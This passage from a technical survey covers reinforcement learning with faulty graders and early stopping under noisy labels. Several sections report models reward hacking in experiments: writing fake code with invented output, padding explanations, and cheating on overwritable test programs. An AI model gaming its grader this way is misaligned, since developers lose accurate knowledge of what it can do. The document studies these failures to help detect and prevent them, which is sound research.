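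With fixed labels, the learning speed of a pattern depends on its eigenvalue, but in reinforcement learning it depends on how often the model tries a behavior and how much more reward that behavior earns than the alternatives. At the same D and σ, a behavior that appears in 1% of answers grows about 80 times more slowly than one that appears in 10%. The rarer behavior's growth accelerates as it becomes more common.

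### Random grading errors

A grader's true-positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Rad and colleagues define J as the first rate minus the second. A perfect grader has a J of 1, a grader that guesses has a J of 0, and one that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones has a negative J. If its errors are random, the share p of wrong answers to a question changes at the rate

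dp/dt = −η (J/σ(p)) p²(1 − p)².

Here σ(p) is √(a(1 − a)), and a is the share of all answers the grader accepts. Wrong answers disappear if J is positive and become dominant if J is negative.

Suppose a grader accepts 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so J is 0.5. When half the answers are wrong, it accepts 45% of all answers and σ is about 0.5. The share of wrong answers then falls at a rate of 0.063η, half the 0.125η with a perfect grader.

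The faulty grader slows learning more as the model improves. According to the equation, cutting wrong answers from 50% to 10% takes about 2.4 times as long as with a perfect grader, and cutting them from 50% to 1% takes about five times as long. When nearly every answer is correct, a perfect grader's rewards hardly vary, so dividing by σ magnifies the signal from the few remaining mistakes. The faulty grader still rejects 30% of the correct answers at random, which keeps σ large.

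Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate," because noise with a positive J changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. They tested the prediction by training a three-billion-parameter model to write Python programs while randomly flipping the grader's verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training. The table gives its accuracy after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

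| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The equation can also explain the difference between the two graders with a J of 0.3. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would at first learn more than twice as fast with the grader whose only errors are rejecting correct answers. That grader never accepts a wrong answer, so the few answers it accepts get very large advantages.

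When errors are random and J is positive, stopping early reduces accuracy because the model is still improving. But training longer doesn't always recover all the accuracy lost to noise. The runs with noisy graders had not caught up after 1,410 steps, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether they ever would.

Many developers also penalize drift from the starting model, which changes the end point. The penalty pulls p back toward its starting value, so training settles where this pull balances the reward. Suppose half the answers are wrong at the start and the penalty's strength is a tenth of η. With the penalty in the equation, wrong answers settle at about 7% with a perfect grader and about 18% with the grader whose J is 0.5, however long training continues.

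*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes how much these losses vary. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped rewards at random under a fixed training budget with a drift penalty, and their models lost between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points. The team had also removed a standard limit on how far each update can change the model, and restoring it in a short test raised accuracy by about six points.

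Lv and colleagues trained a Qwen model with a grader that reversed its verdicts on 40% of the questions. The model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when trained with a correct grader. A Llama model collapsed when the grader reversed its verdicts on 30%. J was still 0.4, so the equation predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

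Random errors leave J fixed because the model can't make them more likely. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied graders with systematic errors. They trained two models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers at a time. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and in each step the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions. No question came up twice, so the models could not memorize individual verdicts, but they could still learn the rule behind the grader's mistakes. The researchers could check every answer exactly, so they knew the true accuracy throughout.

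| Grader | Final accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Final accuracy, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing one particular word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
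| Accepts any answer containing a different word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid answers the grader wrongly rejected. In an extreme version, the grader rejected every answer in English, and the Qwen model switched to Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Accuracy rose and then leveled off with the grader that accepted near misses. By about step 50, this grader was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers. Almost all the answers in a group then got the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from.

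The effect of rewarding each word depended on the habits that came with it. The first word usually accompanied sound solutions, so the model added it and mostly kept calculating correctly. The second came with a habit of writing fake code and making up its output. At the start, the model got only about a fifth of the sums right, so an answer with the rewarded word earned a reward far more often than an ordinary attempt. Training reinforced the fake-code habit until the model could hardly do the sums.

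The equation for random errors doesn't predict this collapse, because the grader accepted every correct answer and so J was never negative. But the equation assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted. In this experiment, the accepted wrong answers shared a pattern that the model could repeat on any question.

To predict which outcome a grader's mistake will produce, Egashira and colleagues measure its conditional advantage:

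C = (1/|S|) Σ A*(y), summed over the answers y in S.

S is the set of answers that contain the pattern the grader wrongly rewards, and A* is the advantage each answer would get from a perfect grader. C is positive if answers with the pattern are better than average and negative if they are worse. The researchers then trained the OLMo model once for each of 51 three-word phrases, using a grader that accepted any answer containing that phrase.

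Phrases with a positive C led to a plateau whether or not they were common at the start. The rarer ones spread along with the correct answers. Phrases with a negative C led to collapse if they were common at the start. Rarer ones disappeared as the model learned to answer correctly without them, so they did no harm.

Gupta and Joshi summarize this as a rule that the damage follows conditional advantage times starting frequency. The individual results look more like a threshold. Two phrases had nearly the same conditional advantage (−0.13 and −0.14), but one appeared in 12.8% of answers at the start and the other in 5.9%. Rewarding the more frequent phrase left the model with 2% accuracy, while rewarding the other did almost no damage, leaving accuracy at 89%. This suggests that the outcome depends on whether the model learns the phrase or the correct answers faster.

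The grader's error rate before training predicts the outcome poorly. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the grader accepted by keeping only those on one side of the correct answer. This lowered the initial error rate but worsened final accuracy, probably because the model learned to aim too high or too low. The word that caused the collapse did not harm a third model that never used it. Accepting answers with that word only half the time also prevented the collapse.

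### When accepted errors gain on correct answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived an exact condition for accepted errors to increase as a share of all accepted answers. They assume that the grader accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and that training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate. Answers then fall into three groups, which are correct answers (C), accepted errors (E) and rejected answers (R). For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its total probability, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters makes the group more likely fastest. If q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, q grows exactly when

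(s_E − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q‖s_E − s_C‖² > 0.

The first term measures what Moya and colleagues call leakage. It is positive if changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct ones. The second term is never negative. It reflects the share of the reward that already goes to errors and increases with q if the directions stay the same, so errors can reinforce their own growth.

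The condition is easiest to see in a model that chooses among three fixed answers, one from each group, with a separate adjustable score for each. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so errors gain only if they make up more than half of the accepted answers. In a language model, the same parameters affect many answers, and learning to satisfy the grader may make both correct answers and errors more likely. If the first term were −0.2 and the second still 2q, errors would gain whenever their share exceeded 10%. If the first term were zero or positive, they would gain at any share above zero.

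Accuracy can keep rising for a while after errors start to gain. Suppose a grader accepts 60% of answers and a fifth of those are wrong, so 48% of all answers are correct. Later it accepts 90%, of which 40% are wrong, and accuracy has risen to 54%. Later still it accepts 99%, of which 60% are wrong, and accuracy has fallen to 40%, although the grader's average reward rose throughout. In general, accuracy falls once

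a · dq/dt > (1 − q) · da/dt,

where a is the acceptance rate. The left side is the accuracy lost as accepted answers shift toward errors, and the right side is the accuracy gained as acceptance rises. When the grader already accepts nearly everything, little of that gain is left.

Moya and colleagues simulated reinforcement learning with a faulty grader, using a simple model that chooses one answer for each input. When 10% of the answers the grader accepted were wrong at the start, accuracy rose throughout the simulation. When 30% were wrong, accuracy rose and then fell, and when 50% were wrong, it fell from the beginning. Early stopping therefore helps only in the 30% case. At 10% it ends training while accuracy is still rising, and at 50% the starting model is already the most accurate.

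They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, with a grader that checked only the end of each answer. At first, the model gave correct answers about as often as it gave wrong answers that the grader accepted. After 20 rounds of training, the grader accepted 99.4% of its answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct.

### How soon models exploit a grader

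The length of a stopping window depends on how long an exploitable error takes to become common. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured this time with language models as graders. They trained a small model to give 14 kinds of worthless answers at controlled, low rates, then trained it on mathematics problems against seven graders that wrongly accepted some of those answers.

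They predict the onset from a flaw's exposure, the number of rewards that answers containing it earn per step at the start. If the model writes 256 answers per step, 2% of them contain the flaw and the grader accepts half of those, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2.56. In all 12 of the main runs in which the model came to exploit the grader, the first flaw to take hold had the highest exposure. It was the flaw the grader accepted most readily in only six of those runs, and the flaw the model produced most often in only two.

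The time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to the exposure, so a flaw that earned rewards twice as often took hold about twice as soon. Each flaw had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by onset. The growth equation gives the same relationship if σ stays constant. While x is small, its growth rate is proportional to Dx², so the time the flaw needs to become common is proportional to 1/(Dx₀), where x₀ is its starting frequency. If the grader rarely accepts other answers, Dx₀ is proportional to the exposure.

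Models exploited the graders only on hard problems. When most honest attempts fail, a wrong answer that the grader accepts is often the only answer in its group to earn a reward, which gives it about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy problem. This makes early stopping less effective, because correct answers are also rare on hard problems and the model therefore learns them slowly.

Exposure predicts which error comes first within a run, but an error's starting frequency doesn't determine its onset across training setups. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs in which models learned to program with an exploitable grader. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the grader. Some models that exploited the grader more often at the start took much longer to reach onset. Onset also varied with the learning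 rate, number of answers per problem and problem order, and even between repeated runs of the same setup. Putting easy problems before hard ones made exploitation worse. In one test, a better ordering of the same problems let models train 96.6% longer before onset.

Other studies also report a wide range of onset times. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in language models that graded answers against a list of criteria. They date the onset to the step at which the biased reward has clearly diverged from an unbiased one and the model being trained often uses the shortcut. The table gives their results, as Gupta and Joshi report them, with those of other experiments. The number of answers per step can differ greatly between experiments, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

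| Grader | What happened | Training step | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that accepts near misses | Accepts nearly all wrong answers | About 50 | Egashira and colleagues |
| Test program that the model can overwrite | Two of six models that had seen examples of cheating begin to cheat | Within 100 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Language model giving yes-or-no verdicts | Five of ten runs collapse, mostly into empty answers | By about 170 | Gupta and Joshi |
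| Program that checks labels but not the rule behind them | True reward stalls while the grader's reward rises | From about 250 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Language model trained as a grader | True reward declines while the grader's reward rises | Near 450 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Language models with planted biases | Six of eight biases exploited | 68 to 478 | Gupta and Joshi |

### Whether there is a window for stopping

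The idea that true reward first rises and then falls comes from earlier work on reward models learned from human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one learned reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, so they could measure it while optimizing a different, imperfect model of it. Gupta and Joshi cite this work as showing that optimizing a learned proxy eventually leads to overoptimization, meaning that further gains in the proxy reward no longer improve the true reward and can reduce it.

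A learned reward model scores answers on a continuous scale, so the model being trained can keep finding answers that score slightly higher. A grader that only accepts or rejects answers provides no further training signal once it accepts all of them. This is one reason some of the newer experiments end in a plateau instead of a decline.

The run in which true reward began to decline near step 450 probably had a useful window for early stopping, if accuracy had risen before then. So did Moya and colleagues' simulation that started with 30% errors. Stopping a run at a plateau saves computing power and may keep a shortcut from spreading further, but it doesn't recover the missing accuracy. With the grader that accepted near misses, the Qwen model ended about 16 percentage points lower than with a correct grader, and no earlier checkpoint would have closed that gap.

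*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured the true reward of every answer exactly. The models explained why a computer policy had allowed or blocked an action, and a program could calculate which facts had determined the decision. On new policies, a four-billion-parameter model's true reward rose from 0.731 before reinforcement learning to an average of 0.871 over two runs after 150 steps with the exact grader.

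They then used a grader that checked whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when only three mattered. Within the first third of training, it padded more than the models in the other runs. By the end, the faulty grader scored it 0.940, but its true reward had fallen to 0.667, lower than before training.

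Another grader checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. The model could name it almost from the start, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal. True reward ended at 0.714, close to its starting value, and stopping earlier would have made little difference.

A fall in true reward doesn't always mean that training should end. When Egashira and colleagues' grader accepted answers with the harmful word 80% of the time instead of always, the Qwen model's accuracy at first fell as if it would collapse, but it began to recover after about step 100 and eventually reached a moderate level. Stopping during the fall would have left a worse model, as it would have in the grokking experiments.

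### Leaky tests that did not lead to growing errors

Most of these experiments used planted flaws or graders that models could easily fool. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied mistakes in tests that developers already use. A widely used set of programming tasks has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them all. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of these tasks for 400 steps, using the original tests as the grader. For comparison, Zhang trained another copy of the model on the same tasks, using about a hundred extra tests per task instead of the originals. Zhang ran each version with five random seeds.

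The original tests gave 8.4 percentage points more reward during training, but this barely affected what the models learned. On new tasks, models trained with the extra tests were 0.20 points more accurate, with a 95% upper limit of 0.75 points. Both versions improved on the starting model. In the first quarter of training, 14.5% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, compared with 15.2% in the last quarter. Nearly half of the programs that failed the extra tests were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extra tests.

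To check whether 400 steps were too few, Zhang trained two other small models for 800 steps. The share of groups in which every program the grader accepted was wrong didn't grow in either model. The evidence is weaker for the second model, because its experiment would have missed a rise of about four percentage points roughly 63% of the time.

These errors could have spread, because in 12% to 14% of the training groups with at least one accepted program, depending on the model, every accepted program failed the extra tests. But when a correct program and an accepted error appeared in the same group, they earned the same reward, so training did not favor the error over the correct program. Untrained models already wrote most of the common wrong programs, which suggests that the tests selected existing mistakes rather than introducing new ones.

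Another likely reason is that the mistakes had little in common. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. A habit such as padding an explanation works on almost every question, so each reward makes it more common everywhere. But when a program is rewarded because three particular tests miss its bug, the model learns little it can apply to the next task. Stopping early would not have helped these models, because accepted errors stayed at about the same level while the models slowly improved.

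Zhang limits the conclusion to models of this size, short tasks and the number of steps tested. Larger models on longer tasks might find one way of writing programs that passes weak tests on many tasks, and such an error could spread as the planted ones did.

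## Choosing when to stop supervised training without clean labels

In most experiments so far, researchers found the best stopping point by scoring every checkpoint against labels they knew to be correct. A developer who has only error-prone labels can hold some of them out as a noisy validation set and keep the checkpoint whose predictions match them most often. Whether that checkpoint is also the most accurate depends on the kind of errors in the labels.

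### Scoring checkpoints on labels with random errors

Suppose there are K classes and a share r of the held-out labels is wrong, with each wrong label equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong classes. Let a be the model's true accuracy. When a label is right, the model matches it if the model is right too. When a label is wrong, the model matches it only by making a mistake and landing on the same wrong class, which has a chance of 1/(K − 1). The measured accuracy is therefore

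(1 − r)a + r(1 − a)/(K − 1).

Accuracy measured against the noisy labels rises with true accuracy a as long as the fraction of wrong labels r is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes, that limit is 90%. With ten classes and 40% of the labels wrong, a checkpoint with a true accuracy of 90% scores 54.4% and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 48.9%. Both scores are far below the true accuracies, but the better checkpoint still scores higher, so a developer can choose between them.

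The formula holds only for examples outside the training set, because a model can memorize the errors it trains on. In the digit experiment with 40% of the labels wrong, the network matched 98.7% of its training labels after 200 epochs, but its accuracy on new images had fallen to 65.9%.

Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, derived the same relationship and tested it on MNIST with 36% of the labels wrong. They plotted the network's noisy score against its true accuracy after every epoch, and the points fell almost exactly on the predicted line.

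Random errors in the validation labels make differences between checkpoints harder to see. If a fraction r of the labels is wrong and there are K classes, a one-point difference in true accuracy changes the measured score by 1 − rK/(K − 1) points. For ten classes, that is 0.56 points when 40% of the labels are wrong and 0.11 points when 80% are. In a validation set of 500 images, 0.11 points is about half an image.

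### Errors that the validation score rewards

Now suppose the labelers consistently make the same mistake on 10% of inputs. A model that copies all their mistakes and is otherwise right scores 100% on the held-out labels, while a model that is always right scores 90%. If a model copies a share q of the mistakes and is right about everything else, it scores 90 + 10q percent, and its true accuracy is 100 − 10q percent. Each point it gains on the validation set by copying mistakes therefore lowers its true accuracy by a point. A larger validation set makes a developer more confident in the score, but the highest score still goes to the model that copies the most mistakes.

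The mistakes don't have to be perfectly consistent. If annotators call 60% of snowy wolves huskies, a model that calls them all huskies matches 60% of those labels, while a correct model matches only 40%. Toner and Storkey call label errors class-preserving if they leave every input's most likely label unchanged, so the errors on snowy wolves are not class-preserving. In one experiment, Toner and Storkey mislabeled digits as other digits at increasing rates, and the most likely label changed once the error rate passed 33%. Stopping by noisy labels gave the same accuracy as stopping by clean labels below that rate, but the two accuracies diverged as soon as the rate was exceeded.

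Class-preserving errors can still mislead. Toner and Storkey proved that the best noisy score always identifies the most accurate model, whatever the data and the candidate models, only when the errors are uniformly random and class-preserving. Pair-flip errors show what can go wrong. Suppose 40% of the images of each digit carry the label of the next digit. If a model gives the right digit for a share a of images and the next digit for a share b, its measured accuracy is

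0.6a + 0.4b.

A checkpoint with a = 90% and b = 2% scores 54.8%, and another with a = 86% and b = 14% scores 57.2%. A developer would therefore choose the less accurate checkpoint. A perfect classifier would score 60%, so the method would choose correctly if one of the checkpoints were perfect.

Toner and Storkey found a case like this with decision trees, which classify inputs by applying a series of simple tests. They trained trees of increasing depth on data with 42% pair-flip errors. The tree with the best noisy score had a true accuracy 18% below that of the most accurate tree. But when they trained a neural network on the same data, the noisy score and the true accuracy peaked at almost the same epoch.

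They say their theory doesn't explain why neural networks do so much better. The formula suggests one possible reason. The second checkpoint above scores well because, on 8% of images, it replaced other mistakes with next-digit mistakes. An already accurate network makes few other mistakes, so as it fits the label errors, it mostly replaces right answers with next-digit answers. Each such change lowers the measured score as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

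A developer who knows the error rates can correct the score. For example, with two classes and 40% of the labels flipped, each match with a held-out label can count as 3 and each mismatch as −2. A correct prediction scores 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1 on average and a wrong one scores 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0, so the average score equals the true accuracy. The same approach works with more classes if the developer knows how often annotators confuse each pair. But it can fail when the error rates vary from input to input, and estimating the rates usually requires some clean labels or further assumptions.

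Toner and Storkey then tested the rule, which they call Noisy Early Stopping, on ten datasets with artificial errors and six loss functions. They stopped training when the noisy score had not improved for ten epochs and kept the best checkpoint. For comparison, they also did runs that used clean labels to decide when to stop and runs that trained to the end. On MNIST with random errors and the usual cross-entropy loss, final accuracy was 88.4% when they stopped using noisy labels, 88.3% using clean labels and 34.2% without early stopping.

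In 93% of the 60 combinations, stopping by noisy labels did at least as well as stopping by clean ones or had an overlapping range of results. This criterion is easy to meet when results vary a lot. With one loss function on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, stopping by noisy labels averaged 53.9% with a standard deviation of 27.9 points, while stopping by clean labels averaged 75.1%. The ranges overlap, but a developer relying on noisy labels could have ended up with a very poor model.

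Using noisy labels to decide when to stop beat training to the end in 75% of the combinations. On CIFAR-10 with class-dependent errors, training to the end was better with all six loss functions, and it also beat using clean labels to decide when to stop. Clean labels didn't help there because the patience, the number of epochs to wait for an improvement, was too short. Accuracy must have risen again after the ten-epoch wait ended. Toner and Storkey warn that double descent can cause such a late rise when the error rate is low.

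### Watching for changes in the model's predictions

Holding out labels also leaves less data for training. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2024), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, proposed a rule called Label Wave that needs no validation set. It works as follows:

1. After each epoch, record the class the model predicts for every training example.
2. Count how many of these predictions have changed since the previous epoch.
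3. Average this count over the last k epochs to smooth out random variation.
4. Whenever the average reaches a new low, save the model.
5. Stop when p epochs in a row have failed to produce a new low, and keep the last saved model.

If ŷ_i(t) is the predicted class of example i after epoch t, the count in the second step is

PC(t) = the number of examples i for which ŷ_i(t) ≠ ŷ_i(t − 1).

The recorded labels don't enter this calculation at all. They affect it only through training.

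Yuan and colleagues based the rule on a pattern they saw when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong at random. At first, the predictions changed less often as the network learned what the classes look like. Around the epoch with the best test accuracy, they began to change more often again. After that epoch, even among the correctly labeled training images, more than half no longer stayed correctly classified for eight epochs in a row. Much later, the predictions stabilized a second time as the network memorized individual labels. The rule therefore has to stop training at the first low point in how often predictions change, since a later one may come after memorization.

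Label Wave usually selected a model less than one percentage point below the best epoch across a wide range of networks, datasets and training settings. The gap was between 0.25 and 0.93 points for random error rates from 20% to 80%, and between 0.13 and 0.45 points for human labels from CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N.

A stopping rule can't do better than the best epoch in a run, so the model it selects can come close to that epoch's accuracy and still be poor. When 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong and the errors depended on the image, Label Wave came within half a percentage point of the best epoch's accuracy, but that accuracy was only 20.6%. With the same share of random errors, it was 37.5%.

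Yuan and colleagues also compared Label Wave with ordinary validation on CIFAR-10 with 40% random errors. Accuracy was 81.6% with Label Wave, 80.3% when they held out 5% of the data for validation, and 77.4% when they held out 30%. Much of this advantage comes from training on more data. In a separate test, they used the same subset of images either to count prediction changes or as a validation set, and the number of changes followed test accuracy more closely.

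Label Wave doesn't work when the predictions never become less stable, as can happen with very few wrong labels or strong safeguards against overfitting. Yuan and colleagues note that early stopping may be unnecessary in those cases. Systematic errors could also leave the predictions stable, so stability doesn't show that the network has avoided learning wrong labels. For example, a network that learns from the start to classify every airplane on the ground as an automobile would keep doing so, and counting changes in its predictions would not reveal the error.

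### Accuracy lost under each rule

Baygorrea and Gomes also compared several stopping rules in their digit experiment. They used half of the 10,000 test images for validation, with newly drawn wrong labels at the same rate as in the training set. They used the other half, with correct labels, to measure how much accuracy each rule lost compared with the best epoch. The table gives this loss in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

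| Stopping rule | 20% of labels wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train for all 200 epochs | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Stop at the peak of statistical complexity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
| Noisy validation with 5,000 images | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Noisy validation with 1,000 images | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
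| Noisy validation with 500 images | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Label Wave without averaging | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Label Wave averaged over three epochs | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Label Wave averaged over five epochs | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 5.6 |

Waiting for the training loss to level off is hardly better than not stopping at all. The loss keeps falling while the network memorizes wrong labels, so by the time it levels off, the network has already memorized most of them.

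The third rule uses statistical complexity, a measure from physics that multiplies the uncertainty of a prediction by its distance from an even spread over all classes. It is zero when all classes have equal probability or one class has all of it, and highest in between. With up to 40% of the labels wrong, the average complexity over the training images peaked around epoch 4 to 6, close to the best stopping point. With 60% wrong, the network's predictions stayed uncertain until it began to memorize, and the peak came around epoch 20. Tests at only the lower error rates would have missed this failure.

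Noisy validation and Label Wave both worked well up to a 60% error rate. At 80%, the size of the validation set started to matter, as the formula predicts. Averaging also began to hurt Label Wave, because every two epochs added to the average delayed stopping by about one epoch, while accuracy peaked around epoch 3 and then fell quickly. The patience setting made no difference at any of these four error rates.

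The rules did little harm when no labels were wrong. Noisy validation lost at most 0.4 points, and the versions of Label Wave in the table lost at most 0.6.

Both rules also worked under pair-flip errors. Averaged over error rates from 10% to 40%, the loss on the digits was 0.7 points for noisy validation with 1,000 images, 0.9 for Label Wave without averaging, 4.7 for the complexity rule and 18.2 for training to the end. On Fashion-MNIST, at error rates of 20% and 40%, the losses were 2.0, 1.7, 4.0 and 20.1, in the same order. In all these tests, the correct label was still the most common one for each class. The experiments used one small network, and none of the errors depended on the individual image, so the results don't show how the rules would perform on human raters' mistakes.

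Baygorrea and Gomes also used clean labels to choose among 16 stopping rules that use no held-out data, ranking them by accuracy on correctly labeled images. They selected Label Wave without averaging, which lost a mean of only 0.5 points when they tested it on other runs and images. A developer without clean labels would have to guess how many epochs to average over. Results from another setup may not be a safe guide, since averaging over three epochs tracked test accuracy most closely in the original Label Wave experiments.

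### Stopping different layers at different times

All these rules stop training the whole network at once. In *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Bai, Yang and colleagues found that wrong labels affect some layers sooner than others. They trained an image classifier on wrong labels for different numbers of epochs, froze its earlier layers, and retrained the rest from scratch on correct labels. The resulting accuracy showed how much the wrong labels had damaged the frozen layers. Layers near the output reached their best state sooner and deteriorated more afterward than layers near the input.

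This suggests training the early layers for longer, which they call progressive early stopping. For CIFAR-10, they divided the network into three parts and trained it in three stages:

1. Train the whole network for 25 epochs, then freeze the first part.
2. Reset the other two parts to random weights, train them for seven epochs, and freeze the second part.
3. Reset the final layer and train it for five epochs.

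The early layers get more time to learn useful features, while the final layer, which turns those features into labels, gets little time to fit the errors. Compared with ordinary early stopping, this raised accuracy from 70.8% to 75.9% when half the labels were wrong at random, and from 74.7% to 77.1% when 40% were wrong in ways that depended on the image. With 45% pair-flip errors, the gain was smaller, from 60.6% to 62.4%, and well within the variation between runs.

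The method replaces one stopping time with three, and Toner and Storkey ask how a developer would choose them without clean data. Bai and colleagues used the same values for every kind of error, which is some evidence that the exact values don't need retuning for each kind.

Bai and colleagues also used the network trained with progressive early stopping to decide which training labels to trust, keeping a label if the network agreed with it. With 45% pair-flip errors, only 73% of the labels they kept were correct, about the same as with ordinary early stopping. Any later training that relies on the kept labels will reinforce the errors among them. Progressive early stopping, like ordinary early stopping, depends on the network learning the right pattern first. Bai and colleagues express this as a requirement that correct labels be in the majority within each recorded class.

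### Holding the model to its early answers

Early-learning regularization, the training method from Liu and colleagues that did well on CIFAR-10N, lets training continue but discourages the network from abandoning what it predicted early on. It adds a second term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

L = L_CE + (λ/n) Σ_i ln(1 − ⟨p_i, t_i⟩).

L_CE is the cross-entropy on the recorded labels, n is the number of training examples, and p_i is the list of class probabilities the network currently gives for example i. The target t_i is a running average of the network's past predictions for the same example. The brackets mean multiplying the two lists class by class and adding the results, which gives a number near 1 when both lists put nearly all their probability on the same class. The logarithm then becomes strongly negative, so the loss is lower when the network's current predictions agree with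 its past ones. The constant λ sets the weight of this agreement relative to the recorded labels.

After each update, the target changes according to

t_i(new) = β t_i(old) + (1 − β) p_i,

where β is between 0 and 1. A value close to 1 gives the network's earlier predictions more weight and makes the target slower to change.

The effect is easiest to see in the gradient. For class c, the recorded label contributes p_c − y_c to the push on the network's raw output, where y_c is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. A positive total lowers the output and a negative one raises it. The extra term adds λg_c, where

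g_c = p_c(⟨p, t⟩ − t_c)/(1 − ⟨p, t⟩).

Suppose the network rates an image of a 4 as 90% likely to be a 4 and 10% likely to be a 9, and the target has the same values. Then ⟨p, t⟩ is 0.82 and g is −0.4 for the class 4. If λ is 2.25, the extra term contributes −0.9.

If the image has the wrong label, 9, the label contributes +0.9 for class 4. The extra term contributes −0.9 and cancels this, so the wrong label no longer has any effect. If the label is correct, it contributes only −0.1, because the network has almost fitted it, and the extra term brings the total to −1.0. Correctly labeled examples therefore continue to guide training after ordinary gradient descent would have started fitting the errors.

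On CIFAR-10 with 40% random errors, the method raised accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2%. With class-dependent errors at the same rate, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 90.1%. The gain was smaller on Clothing1M, a set of a million shopping photographs labeled from the surrounding text, where accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.9%.

The same calculation shows that the extra term does harm when the early predictions are wrong. Suppose the network and its target both give the image of a 4 a 90% chance of being a 9. If the label correctly says 4, it contributes −0.9 for that class, but the extra term contributes +0.9, so the correct label has no effect. If the label says 9, the extra term strengthens the mistake. Liu and colleagues assume that the targets don't yet fit the wrong labels at the start of training. This assumption fails for mislabeled examples that a network learns early.

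Liu and colleagues also had to choose the method's own settings, which they did on separate validation sets. Timing matters more directly in a later variant. In *Adaptive Gradient Calibration for Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning*, Liu, Perantoni and colleagues (2025) classify satellite images that show several things at once, such as trees, roads and buildings, but have only one of them labeled. They first train on these incomplete labels and then switch on a similar correction. If they switch too soon, the predictions they rely on are still poor, and if they switch too late, the network has already learned to ignore the missing labels. They decide when to switch by monitoring accuracy on noisy validation labels, since they argue that a fixed schedule often gives worse results.

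An early model can also help a developer find wrong labels. Hergert and Jelasity (2024), in *Detecting Noisy Labels Using Early Stopped Models*, combine the predictions of several checkpoints near the stopping point and flag training labels that differ from the combined prediction. The method requires no changes to training and is competitive with more elaborate ones. The flagged labels are a sensible place to start checking by hand, but they will include some correct labels on unusual examples and miss any errors the early checkpoints have already learned.

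### What a small set of clean labels can show

Since none of these methods can tell an early mistake from an early success, a developer who suspects systematic errors needs some clean labels. If a model's true accuracy is a and the developer checks it on n clean examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(a(1 − a)/n).

When accuracy is near 90%, 1,000 labels give a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points, so the measurement will usually be within two points of the truth. With 100 labels, the standard error is 3 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

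A developer choosing between two checkpoints only needs to know which is more accurate, and this takes fewer labels if both are scored on the same examples. Suppose one checkpoint is right 91% of the time and the other 89%. If the developer tests each on a separate set of 1,000 examples, the standard error of the difference is 1.34 points, so the developer could easily miss the two-point gap.

On a shared set, examples that both checkpoints get right or both get wrong don't affect the comparison. Let B be the number that only the first gets right and C the number that only the second does. The measured difference is (B − C)/n, with a standard error of about

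√(B + C − (B − C)²/n)/n.

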